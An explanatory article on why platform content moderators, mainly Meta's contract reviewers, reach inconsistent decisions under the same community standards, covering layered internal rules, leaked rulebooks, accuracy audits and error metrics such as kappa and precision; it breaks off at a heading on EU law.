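# Inconsistency among platform content moderators applying the same community standards

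## How reviewers apply shared rules, and what counts as inconsistency

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on a social media platform. Each large platform publishes rules for this, called community standards, and relies on software and thousands of people to apply them. Most of these people are frontline reviewers, who judge one post after another and usually work for a contractor rather than the platform. In January 2022, contractors for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed more than 15,000 reviewers at over 20 sites, covering more than 50 languages.

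Reviewers work from the same written rules and still reach different decisions on the same post, or on posts that hardly differ. Meta says in *Helping reviewers make the right calls* that two reviewers would in theory always decide alike, but that judgments can vary when policies are "not sufficiently prescriptive". Besides the wording of the rules, decisions depend on the route a post takes to a reviewer, what the reviewer can see of it and how long the reviewer has. "Inconsistency" also covers several different failures, and better wording would not fix all of them. AI developers face the same difficulty when they pay people to judge chatbot answers under written guidelines, or have another AI model do it.

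### From report to audit

Most of the detailed public record concerns Meta, and one recent case passed through nearly every stage of its process. In November 2025 a large Indian news organisation posted a video to Facebook in which a woman on a bus films the man beside her as he tries to grope her, and then confronts him. The caption praised her and raised the issue of women's safety. The same day, a user reported the post as sexual exploitation. The Oversight Board, the independent body that Meta set up to rule on disputed posts, describes what happened next in its 2026 decision *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment*.

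Posts enter the review system through user reports or automated flags. Meta's software scans posts, removes many violations before anyone sees them and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, according to the company's *How review teams work*. Software also ranks what reviewers should look at first, so a report does not guarantee human review. When a fabricated video of a Scottish councillor appeared on Facebook in November 2025, the councillor and one other person reported it, and both appealed when it stayed up. Nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Oversight Board raised the case, according to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*.

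Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes how Meta's system routes reports by language or type of violation to a team with the matching training, where each reviewer works through a queue. Reviewers cannot choose their posts because the system assigns them at random, according to Meta's *Why Claims of Bias in Our Content Review Process Are Wrong* (2023). Each decision takes seconds. Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) puts the typical load at hundreds of items a day.

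The first reviewers judged that the bus video broke the rules. After an additional review, it was sent from frontline reviewers to policy specialists, which the industry calls escalation. Reviewers at every stage agreed, and in December Meta removed the post, recorded a strike against the page and temporarily restricted some of the page's features. The news organisation appealed, and a human reviewer upheld the removal. Meta concluded that it had been wrong only after the Oversight Board selected the case. It then restored the video with a warning screen and an age limit.

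Apart from appeals, auditors re-examine a sample of decisions. In 2023 Meta said these audits were weekly and covered a random sample from all review teams. The auditor's decision counts as correct, and a reviewer's accuracy is the share of their decisions that match the auditor's. An outside advisory group found the audit well designed "if executed as described", according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). The group was assessing the audit's design, not how it was carried out.

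People now fill fewer of these stages. In March, Meta (2026) announced that AI systems would take over repetitive review work during the next few years and that it would rely less on contractors, but that its community standards would not change. By June, large language models had replaced about half of the requests for human review, according to Financial Times sources cited in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), though appeals still usually went to people. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that staff have since described some of the remaining teams as down to two-thirds or half of their former size. The Oversight Board, which has had confidential access to the new system, asked in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) for evidence on how such systems compare with human review. The evidence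 on human reviewers therefore describes an arrangement that Meta is winding down, though the rules they applied remain in force.

### The layers of rules

The phrase "the same rules" is imprecise, because a reviewer works from several texts at once. The public community standards are the top layer. Meta's policy team considers proposed changes and decides which of them go to the Policy Forum, an internal meeting, according to Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021). The company has published minutes of its policy meetings since late 2018 (Facebook, 2018).

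The company supplements its public rules with internal guidance that it does not publish in full. The guidance defines terms and turns general prohibitions into tests that a reviewer can apply quickly. In one case, the Oversight Board found that reviewers had instructions to count a serious physical injury as a "medical condition" under the bullying rules, but users had no way of knowing this.

Question-and-answer documents cover cases the guidance leaves open. When reviewers keep running into the same problem, policy staff write down a ruling; Meta calls its collection Known Questions. Word lists are the most mechanical layer. They contain slurs and the names of banned organisations. Meta gives reviewers a tool that highlights these terms by region. Frontline reviewers can send comments on policy, but the company's own staff maintain the texts. In weekly meetings about enforcement problems,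 Meta decides which layer to change. If a slur is missing from the list, staff update the internal documentation and retrain reviewers. If a whole type of content is missing from the public standards, they rewrite the policy with outside experts.

These layers can contradict one another. The Board's decision on the Indian bus video also dealt with one from Brazil, in which a woman had filmed a man on a bus holding his clothed genitals. Reviewers removed it as a "creepshot", a secretly taken sexual image. The public rule prohibits such an image only if the person sharing it means to mock, sexualise or identify the subject. But the internal guidance required reviewers to remove any depiction of public masturbation that identified someone, even if the post condemned the act. The reviewers followed their instructions, and Meta later said the removal was wrong.

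Facebook once misplaced an internal guidance document, so reviewers did not apply it. The company learned of this only because a user appealed to the Oversight Board.

Some exceptions are available only on escalation, so frontline reviewers cannot grant them. The Indian video qualified for one such exception, which allows footage of non-consensual touching that raises awareness, contains no nudity, avoids sensationalism and does not identify the victim. A careful frontline reviewer and a careful policy specialist can therefore reach opposite decisions on the same post without either making a mistake.

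### Four kinds of inconsistency

The simplest kind of inconsistency is reviewer disagreement, in which different people reach different decisions on the same post under the same rules. It happens among specialists too. A Meta reviewer with regional expertise concluded that the Indian video did not meet the conditions for the awareness-raising exception, and the company later concluded that it met all of them. Measuring disagreement properly requires a test in which several people judge the same post without knowing each other's answers. Everyday moderation seldom includes such a test. Automation handles identical reports so that teams do not have to review the same thing repeatedly, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). Appeals bring second opinions only on decisions that somebody contested.

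Like-case inconsistency occurs when one post stays up and another comes down, though both should be treated the same under the rules. It is harder to prove, because someone must first judge that the posts are alike. It can also arise when reviewers agree with each other, if some posts get fuller review than others. Under cross-check, a Meta programme for listed users, a post that appeared to break the rules stayed up until reviewers had considered every exception and context-specific provision. The Oversight Board found that ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach reviewers who could do that.

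A single reviewer may also change their mind and remove on Friday what they kept on Monday. Tiredness could explain this, but so could a new version of the rules, in which case nothing has gone wrong. Blackwell notes that the policies change frequently, so anyone comparing old decisions needs to know which version applied on each date.

Reviewers who make the same mistake score well if only their agreement with one another is measured, even though their decisions contradict the reference decision. Gizmodo reported that six of the seven human reviewers got the decision wrong in a group of cases about abortion posts. In another case, two reviewers removed a post that qualified under an allowance for news reporting on dangerous organisations, and Meta told the Oversight Board that it could not explain why.

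Reviewers share their training and guidance, so a flaw in either leads them all to make the same errors. A company can even raise agreement by making its rules cruder. In the case about news reporting, Meta said that it prefers reviewers not to infer what a user intended, because avoiding such inferences reduces subjectivity and bias and keeps the policy workable at scale. When the intention is unclear, reviewers remove the post. This instruction is easy to apply uniformly, but it results in the removal of news reports that don't state their purpose.

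Accuracy scores measure how often a reviewer agrees with an auditor, not how often reviewers agree with each other. Two reviewers who each match the auditor on 90% of posts may make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different posts and disagree on 20% of them all. The reference decision is also somebody's judgement, and it can change. Meta's specialists, for example, had confirmed the removal of the Indian video before the company reversed it.

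### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement can overstate how consistent reviewers are, regardless of who was right. Suppose two reviewers see the same 1,000 posts, most of them harmless, and decide as follows.

| | Reviewer B removes | Reviewer B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A removes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Reviewer A keeps | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two moderators agree on 900 of 1,000 posts, or 90%. But each removes only one post in ten. If they chose those posts at random, they would both remove 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and both keep 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would still agree on 82%.

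Kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these reviewers are a little under halfway between the two. The 850 posts that no reviewer removed account for most of the 90% agreement. Of the 150 posts that at least one reviewer removed, the reviewers agreed on only 50, or a third. These figures would stay the same if an auditor decided that all 50 joint removals were mistakes, because they measure only whether the reviewers agreed.

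### Where the differences come from

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes three sources of divergence in people's judgments: error, ambiguity and disagreement. An item is often ambiguous because the person judging it lacks context. People who disagree may each be sure of their answer, because the instructions leave something open or because they see the matter differently. In moderation, this gives five possible causes of inconsistency (error, an ambiguous post, missing context, gaps in the rules and differing views), and several can apply to a single post.

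Sometimes the rule is ambiguous. The exception that eventually allowed the Indian video does not cover footage in a "sensational context", and the policy does not define that phrase.

A post may be open to more than one reading. In one case, a councillor appears in a fabricated video to welcome refugees even if they commit rape. A majority of the Oversight Board read this as an accusation against refugees as a group, which Meta's hateful-conduct rule forbids. Meta thought it concerned only some refugees, and a minority of the Board thought it targeted the councillor's supposed views. Haste does not explain the split, because Board members had far more time and information than any frontline reviewer gets.

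A reviewer's screen may not show the relevant context. One of Blackwell's workshop participants pointed out that banter between friends can look like abuse to a stranger. A slur may be an attack or a word that a group has reclaimed, and Meta sometimes supplies background on such words. According to Gizmodo, none of the seven reviewers in the abortion cases was in the United States. Unfamiliarity with American idiom is a plausible cause of their errors, but nobody recorded the actual cause.

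Reviewers also make mistakes under time pressure. According to Meta's *How review teams are trained*, they get at least 80 hours of live instruction, then practise on a copy of the review system. On the job, they have seconds per post and must remember complex policies. Blackwell writes that reviewers who spend longer on a hard case may also hurt the figures managers use to judge them. Facebook denied in 2018 that reviewers had quotas for completed reports, but this does not rule out other kinds of pressure. The 33 participants in Blackwell's workshops came from technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations. Few were contract reviewers, so the workshops are better evidence of how the wider profession sees front-line conditions than of the conditions themselves.

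Finally, reviewers hold different values. One academic told Blackwell that some people will disagree about any post, however toxic, and borderline posts produce much more disagreement. Detailed rules are partly meant to keep reviewers' own views out of the decision, but reviewers still draw on some of those views when a rule asks them to judge mockery or harm.

A remedy for one cause of inconsistency can worsen another. Chen and Zhang asked people to rate how toxic online comments were and tested two remedies. Extra context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of comments, and guidelines developed through group discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth. But when every comment came with extra context, disagreement rose by 3.54%. These raters were scoring comments on a scale, not enforcing a platform's rules, so the effects may differ in size for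 moderators. Choosing the right remedy for moderators would also require knowing the reasons for their decisions, and Meta does not require its reviewers to record reasons beyond classifying the violation.

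## Leaked rulebooks and reviewers' accounts of using them

Reviewers seldom record why they removed a post, but leaked guidance contains the criteria they were supposed to apply. Outsiders can use it to check whether a puzzling decision was a mistake or followed from the rules.

In 2008 Facebook's reviewers worked from a single page that listed things to remove, such as nudity and images of Hitler. It ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. Dave Willner, who joined the content team that year and reviewed about 15,000 photos a day, found this guidance too loose and began to replace it. By the time he left in 2013, the rulebook had grown to 15,000 words, according to a June 2017 ProPublica investigation based on internal documents and interviews.

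Other newspapers published bigger leaks. In May 2017 the Guardian published the Facebook Files, based on more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts (IBTimes UK, *Facebook leak*). In December 2018 the New York Times reported on 1,400 pages from a Facebook employee who thought the company made too many mistakes. The Times found "numerous gaps, biases and outright errors", according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook’s moderation rulebook has issues, according to report* (2018). Facebook objected that its rules were not secret, because it had published its internal guidelines earlier that year. Journalists have still continued to obtain unpublished instructions, including a Meta document of more than 200 pages on acceptable chatbot behaviour that Willison (2025) describes.

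*Facebook's Content Screening Guidelines Leaked* (Morris, 2017) reports that, under the rules in the Facebook Files, a reviewer could leave a violent video alone, mark it as disturbing or delete it. Videos of violent deaths usually stayed up with a warning. With three possible actions, two reviewers may agree that a post is gruesome and still treat it differently.

### White men and black children

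One training slide in ProPublica's documents shows female drivers, black children and white men with a question about which group Facebook protects from hate speech, and the correct answer is white men.

To decide whether to delete an attack on a group, a reviewer splits the description of the group into its traits and checks each one against a list. In 2017 the list was race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. If every trait was on the list, the reviewer deleted slurs, curses, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack on the group. If any trait was not on the list, the group counted as a "subset", and users had much more freedom to attack it.

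| Group | First trait | Second trait | Protected in 2017? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race (on the list) | Sex (on the list) | Yes |
| Black children | Race (on the list) | Age (not on the list) | No |
| Female drivers | Sex (on the list) | Driving (not on the list) | No |
| Radicalised Muslims | Religion (on the list) | Radical views (not on the list) | No |

Adding a trait to a description could therefore remove protection but never add it. A slur against black people broke the rule, while the same slur against black children did not. According to a person familiar with the decision, Facebook left subsets unprotected because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive, and its default was to allow speech. Facebook later closed this gap by treating age as protected when it appears with another protected trait.

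The subset rule explains some decisions that looked like bias or carelessness. After a terrorist attack in London in June 2017, the US congressman Clay Higgins wrote a post about "radicalized" Muslims that ended by calling for them all to be killed. Facebook's reviewers left it up. In May they had removed a post in which the poet Didi Delgado called all white people racist, and Facebook had disabled Delgado's account for a week. Many people would think Higgins's post was worse, but both decisions fit the rule because he attacked a subset of Muslims, while Delgado attacked a whole race.

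Leslie Mac, who runs a racial justice service, lost access to Facebook after writing that white people's silence about public racism is violence. ProPublica thought the post broke no rule, and Facebook apologised and restored the account after TechCrunch wrote about it. Mac's complaint is about how someone applied the rules, whereas Delgado's is about the rule itself. Without the leaked slides, the two removals would look much the same. The slides do not show how a particular reviewer reached a decision, since a reviewer may reach the answer the rule requires for other reasons.

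Reviewers also have to interpret the list of protected traits. In 2019 a reviewer in Phoenix understood that a post calling for the sterilisation of autistic people should stay up because autism was not a protected characteristic, although the list had included "serious disability" two years earlier. By 2025 Meta's training material included an insult about autistic women among the posts to remove. It is unclear whether the rule had changed or reviewers had been reading "serious disability" too narrowly.

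### Fine lines and contradictory examples

Facebook created a separate "quasi-protected" category for migrants after Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe. Users could not call for violence against migrants or dehumanise them, but they could call for their exclusion. According to one document, a user could describe migrants as "filthy" but not as "filth", because the ban on comparing them to dirt or disease applied only to nouns. A reviewer can apply this test in seconds, though readers probably feel little difference between the two words.

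In January 2025 Meta relaxed its hate speech rules, which its policy chief Joel Kaplan said had become "increasingly complicated for us to enforce". The new training material, quoted at length in The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025), illustrates the changes with invented posts marked "Allow" or "Remove". Some of its distinctions are still very fine. It allows "Mexican immigrants are trash!" but not "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on". A reviewer could work out why, since such insults break the rules only when they target a protected group, and immigrants have only partial protection. The material also allows "Trans people are mentally ill" but not "Lesbians are so stupid". According to Schneider's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025), Meta's published rules now include an exception for allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

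Even careful reviewers could not resolve some of the other pairs. The material tells reviewers that "ALL behavioral statements" about groups are now acceptable and gives "Japanese are all Yakuza" as an example. Yet they must still remove "Black people are all drug dealers". Reviewers will keep or remove that post depending on whether they remember the general rule or this example.

At least one example, which applied a slur for transgender people to a photo of a 17-year-old, was wrongly labeled "Allow". After The Intercept published it, Meta said it had meant the example to show a post that reviewers should remove. Reviewers who trained on that page would have shared the mistake.

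Some rules depend on whether particular words appear. Under a 2023 memo that The Intercept (2023) obtained, users could mention banned organisations in 11 contexts, including news reporting, condemnation and satire, but a post had to state its context explicitly. According to the memo, "the onus is on the user to prove" that the exception applies. This fits Meta's statement to the Oversight Board that it did not want reviewers to infer intentions.

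In spring 2026, Meta revised its internal rules so that it could ban users or suppress comments that combined the word "antifa", short for anti-fascist, with "content-level threat signals", according to a leak reported by The Intercept (2026). These signals include bringing a weapon to an event, but also military language and references to past violence, including historic wars. Reviewers would have little trouble agreeing that a post mentions the Second World War, so if they followed the rule as written, they could also agree to restrict a harmless comparison between that war and present-day anti-fascism.

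### Which instruction is current

Reviewers' own accounts show how hard it can be to find the rule that applies. In *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, described working from four "sources of truth". The first was the community standards, which had a public version and a longer internal one. Known Questions, the collection of rulings on difficult cases, added another 15,000 words, and until 2018 reviewers had to cross-check it daily as a separate document. Reviewers also discussed breaking news among themselves and tried to agree on how to handle it. Sometimes they agreed on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk around the office correcting them.

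The fourth source was Workplace, Facebook's internal social network. Official policy changes usually came every other Wednesday, but guidance on current events came almost daily, often as Workplace posts. Software ranked those posts by how much attention they received, not by date. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers told reviewers to remove a video, then told them a few hours later to leave it up. Reviewers followed whichever post they saw first. Six people told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of their feed.

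Reading the official policy updates took reviewers a lot of work. BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* draws on hundreds of leaked pages and 18 policy updates from 2018 and 2019, typically slideshows of 10 to 20 pages. One from December 2018 reclassified the vomiting emoji as possible bullying, then covered dead suicide bombers, images of cannibalism, adults soliciting children and dangerous viral challenges. Each change made sense on its own, but reviewers had to remember all of them.

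Answers to new questions came slowly. When Senator John McCain died of a brain tumour in 2018, aged 81, reviewers had to decide how to handle jokes about his death. Facebook treated mockery of a "premature" death differently from mockery of other deaths, but had not defined "premature". Some reviewers apparently counted every death as premature, and others debated whether McCain had outlived the average American man. Cognizant asked Facebook for a definition only after the televised funeral. A few months later Facebook limited the term to deaths from external causes such as accidents, murder and suicide, so users could mock McCain's death, though not his cancer.

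Reviewers at Cognizant received conflicting instructions about posts on the rapper XXXTentacion, who was shot dead in June 2018. Team leaders first told them to put a warning on posts that mocked his death, and reviewers also acted against posts that condemned him for domestic abuse. Facebook then issued the opposite instruction, on the grounds that he was a "violent criminal". But the written exemption covered only people with convictions, and he had died awaiting trial.

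Exceptions often reached reviewers by other routes. In June 2018 they were told by email to allow praise of the Taliban, which they normally removed, if the post mentioned the group's decision to enter a ceasefire, according to Jmore's *How Facebook Monitors Harmful Content* (2018). Old instructions could also remain in circulation after the rules changed. Facebook admitted that this had happened with a training presentation about Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group in Myanmar that the company banned in April 2018. It denied that the outdated presentation had allowed the group to stay on the platform.

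Reviewers who work from English guidance also have to apply its distinctions to posts in other languages. The distinction between "filthy" and "filth", for example, depends on English grammar, and other languages may have no equivalent pair of words. The New York Times reported that reviewers at times relied on Google Translate. Facebook replied that it did not expect them to and that it gave them training and other resources.

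Contractors filled some of the gaps in the rules themselves. Facebook's rules did not explicitly prohibit images of erotic asphyxiation, so a team leader in Phoenix told reviewers to allow pictures of choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin, three former reviewers told Newton. They also said that Cognizant discouraged them from taking questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying its client. At the same site, one middle manager did most of the interpreting of Facebook's policies, according to reviewers who spoke to BuzzFeed News. This arrangement can make decisions very consistent within one office while they drift away from those made at other offices. An audit that used the same local interpretation would not detect the drift.

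### Accuracy targets and disputes with auditors

Cognizant's reviewers had an accuracy target of 95%. In Phoenix the score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and was about 92% when Newton's article appeared. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the company's site in Tampa, Florida, also scored 92%, against a target of 98%.

One Phoenix reviewer, whom Newton calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of them for review by a Cognizant quality assurance employee, or QA, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of the QA's decisions. Removing the right post under the wrong rule counted as an error. Requiring agreement on the reason is a stricter test than requiring agreement on removal alone, so with an accuracy score of 92%, the 8% of decisions marked wrong could include posts that were correctly removed.

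A sample that small makes an individual's weekly score very noisy. Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of posts. In a random sample of 50, two errors give a score of 96% and three give 94%. This reviewer would make three or more errors, and so miss the target by chance, in about 46% of weeks. A reviewer who is right on only 90% of posts would reach the target about one week in nine.

Reviewers risked losing their jobs if they fell below the target, so they contested decisions marked as errors. They called a successful appeal "getting the point back". Cognizant later required a subject expert, a slightly better-paid contractor, to approve each appeal before it reached the QA. Reviewers also lobbied QAs privately, which the company prohibited. One former QA, Randy, told Newton that reviewers had waited by his car five or six times in a year to intimidate him into changing a ruling, and that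 he began bringing a gun to work.

The reference decision was sometimes the outcome of an argument, and it could also be wrong if the moderator and the auditor made the same mistake. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," Miguel said, pointing out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would be scored as correct. Facebook also checked part of the QAs' work, which would catch some of these errors.

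Reviewers worked under time pressure even without a formal quota. Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post and handled up to 400 a day. Managers asked for an explanation when the number fell into the 200s. Sources told NPR in 2016 that Facebook's contractors decided about one post every ten seconds, a figure the company disputed. A former employee gave the example of the comment "Becky looks pregnant", which might be a compliment or bullying. With no time and little context, the reviewer "pretty much tosses a coin".

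These accounts come from people who were willing to break non-disclosure agreements and who may be unhappier than their colleagues. Facebook told Newton that the stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. When Newton visited Phoenix at the company's invitation, five volunteers said, with their boss beside them, that they felt safe and supported. One of them also said that tricky decisions regularly stumped him. Hutchinson (2026) reports that Meta plans to replace 90% of its content review staff with AI, so these conditions may not last much longer.

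Parts of the testimony are still credible. Cognizant reviewers separately told Newton and BuzzFeed News about late, confusing guidance, and the leaked updates show how often the policy changed. But neither leaks nor interviews can establish a rate of disagreement, and a slide that contains a bad rule does not show how many posts the rule affected. The evidence is also selective. *Expanding the debate about content moderation* observes that journalists tend to build critical stories on "high profile decisions, blunders, and leaks" from the biggest platforms. Thousands of routine decisions about nudity would not make a story. ProPublica went on to gather a different kind of evidence in December 2017, when it tested Facebook's actual rulings.

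### Why companies prefer blunt rules

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. The legislature decides in advance what violates a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, but leaves a police officer or judge to decide afterwards what violates a standard, such as "drive safely". Facebook's one-page guide from 2008 ended with a standard, and its later rulebooks replaced most of the discretion this allowed with rules.

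When Facebook opened its office in Hyderabad, India, it told reviewers to remove sexual content, a former employee told NPR. In a test run, they removed pictures of French kissing, which astonished senior managers. The reviewers had applied the instruction sensibly by local norms, but the managers had assumed that everyone would understand "sexual" as they did.

Facebook wanted the same standards everywhere because friends share posts across borders, and a rule that varied by country would leave some people seeing only part of a conversation. Monika Bickert, then its head of global policy management, told ProPublica that the policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes" because people around the world disagree about what is acceptable. Willner said that Facebook made many millions of decisions a day, so its approach had to be "more utilitarian" than a court's. He also said that Facebook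 had once banned praise of violent resistance to occupation because it did not want to decide who was a freedom fighter. These are reasons to keep reviewers from using their own judgement, even when it would produce a better answer in a particular case.

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write than standards, because someone must decide their content in advance, but that each later decision then takes less work. Rules therefore make most sense when similar cases come up often. Few institutions decide as many similar cases as Facebook does, so the argument strongly favours rules for its everyday work. The argument is weaker where a rule keeps changing, because the company must rewrite and reteach it each time.

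Precise rules lead to some unwanted decisions that better training cannot prevent. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule is a generalisation which people follow even in cases where it fails to serve its purpose. It will catch some things it should not and miss others. When the actor Burt Reynolds died in 2018, fans posted his famous nude magazine photo from 1972. Reviewers told BuzzFeed News that they removed it because it showed pubic hair and because Reynolds had covered himself with an arm, whereas the rules accepted only objects. The removals were consistent, but Facebook did not want them. It blamed automatic detection and announced within a day that it would restore the photos. Reviewers learned of the exception four days later.

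Rules also cannot settle every case in advance. H. L. A. Hart's example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) was a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words their "open texture" and thought no drafter could eliminate it. Facebook's definition of "premature death" resolved the question about McCain, but in June 2019 reviewers debated whether a father and daughter who had drowned at the US border had died a "violent" death. Cognizant's leaders took more than 24 hours to decide that they had.

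Facebook is so large that such cases come up regularly. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) includes a description of Twitter in which one-in-a-million events happen 500 times a day. Even a rule that works for nearly every post regularly leaves reviewers with hard ones, and each clarification gives them more text to remember.

How platforms organise moderation also affects consistency. *Content or Context Moderation?* (Caplan, 2018) draws on interviews with ten major platforms to distinguish three approaches. Small "artisanal" companies such as Vimeo and Patreon moderate mostly by hand, and rule-writing and enforcement tend to happen in the same place. "Community-reliant" platforms such as Reddit leave much of the work to volunteers, who often set norms for their own groups. At "industrial" companies such as Facebook and Google, a policy team writes the rules and a large separate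 workforce applies them. Someone at an artisanal company can ask a colleague what a rule was for, whereas a reviewer at an industrial one has the text, a spreadsheet for questions and perhaps a manager who doesn't know either. Caplan also warns that Facebook is a rare type of organisation, so its leaks are a poor guide to how smaller platforms work.

Gillespie disputes that the trouble lies mainly in passing instructions to reviewers. He told BuzzFeed News that Facebook "pretends like there are clear policies and decisions at the top", even though users keep posting things that nobody there has considered either. Bickert had conceded something similar in 2017, writing that the company tried to find "right answers, even when there aren't any" (Fortune, 2017). Faster communication would have spared reviewers the four-day wait over Reynolds, but they still would not have known on the first day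 whether McCain had died prematurely, because Facebook had not yet decided.

Companies sometimes respond by giving reviewers back some discretion. A reviewer described to BuzzFeed News a post in which someone was clearly selling marijuana but never said that it was for sale. Under the written guidelines, it stayed up. In a later update, the company told reviewers to follow the "spirit of the policy" and delete it. This fixed a foolish result, but reviewers then had to judge when the spirit overrode the text, and they complained that nobody could agree on this.

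YouTube's guidance combines a numerical threshold with a judgement about the public interest. BU Today's *YouTube Is the Latest Media Platform to Loosen Content Moderation* reports that in December 2024 YouTube raised the share of a public-interest video that may break its rules before reviewers remove it from a quarter to a half, without announcing the change. Reviewers can apply this threshold fairly reliably, but they have much more room to disagree about whether a video serves the public interest, even though the guidance lists subjects such as elections, race and immigration. TechSpot's *YouTube relaxes moderation rules to allow more controversial content* reports that YouTube also told reviewers to consult their managers before removing borderline videos. This leaves the hardest judgements to fewer people, but frontline reviewers still have to recognise which videos are borderline.

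## Company error figures and commissioned audits

Outsiders mostly see the decisions that users complain about or journalists uncover. Platforms can randomly sample all their reviewers' decisions, and since 2018 they have published a growing number of error figures. Each figure measures something different, and most combine decisions made by people with those made by software.

### From one case in ten to precision

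In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company's review teams made the wrong call "in more than 1 out of every 10 cases", depending on the type of content. His statement appears in a note on content policy that Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials. The teams were then reviewing more than two million items a day, so an overall error rate of 10% would have meant more than 200,000 wrong decisions daily. Zuckerberg did not say which types of content had the highest error rates, or who had decided that a call was wrong. He blamed the vast majority of mistakes on the difficulty of applying the policies' finer points, rather than on disagreements about what the policies should be.

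After relaxing its rules in January 2025, Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claimed a reduction of more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the first figure, and that spam removals had fallen from 730 million to 366 million over the same few months. If Meta was counting wrongly removed posts, it could have halved the count by removing half as much, without making its decisions more accurate.

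In December 2025 Meta began publishing precision, the share of removed items that broke the rules. Precision in the third quarter was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is much lower because it is the same mistakes divided by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which no reviewer would ever have looked at.

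Meta's rate of mistakes held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists the latest precision figures as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

Zuckerberg's 2018 figure of one wrong call in ten was about human reviewers, and a wrong call could be either removing a harmless post or keeping a violating one. Precision covers only removals, including the many that software makes alone, and a bug can change it without any reviewer deciding differently. The two measures therefore don't show that reviewers were wrong one time in ten in 2018 and still are.

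Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of removed items, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Because these labellers also make mistakes, Meta may ask two of them to judge the same item and a third to settle any disagreement. Meta does not report how often the third person is needed, which would directly measure reviewer disagreement, at least among labellers.

An overall precision figure also depends heavily on spam. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items each quarter but on fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). If Facebook removed 300 million spam posts with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with only 60% precision, for example, overall precision would be about 91%. Raising precision on violent posts from 60% to 95% would increase the overall figure by less than one percentage point,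 although most of the judgement calls are probably in that category. Meta avoids this problem when it counts wrongful removals by measuring precision separately for each type of harm and then adding up the mistakes.

Meta's prevalence figures, which measure how much of what users see breaks the rules, contain better evidence that labellers' decisions vary. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how people labelled the samples. It had given the same explanation for several increases one quarter earlier. If Meta is right, these changes raised the measured prevalence by about half, and reviewers trained at different times would presumably have disagreed about some of those posts.

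### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose 1% of posts break the rules, and a reviewer catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 posts, the reviewer flags 90 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 harmless posts. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%.

About 95% of the reviewer's decisions are correct, which would have just about met Cognizant's target in Phoenix. Most of the flags are still wrong because harmless posts so outnumber violations that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are violations.

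In practice, user reports and software filter posts before a reviewer sees them. The table below shows how the same reviewer would do on a queue where half the posts were violations, and compares the reviewer with a colleague who has the same error rates but makes mistakes on different posts at random.

| Illustration | 1% of posts violate | 50% of posts violate |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right (precision) | 15% | 95% |
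| All decisions that are right (accuracy) | 95% | 93% |
| Posts on which the two colleagues disagree | 10% | 14% |
| Kappa between the two colleagues | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Nothing about the reviewers has changed between the columns. When a company reports higher precision, its reviewers may have improved, or its software may have started sending them more obvious violations. Higher precision can even accompany more disagreement. Here, the reviewers disagree on more posts in the queue where their flags are more reliable.

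### Accuracy figures under EU law

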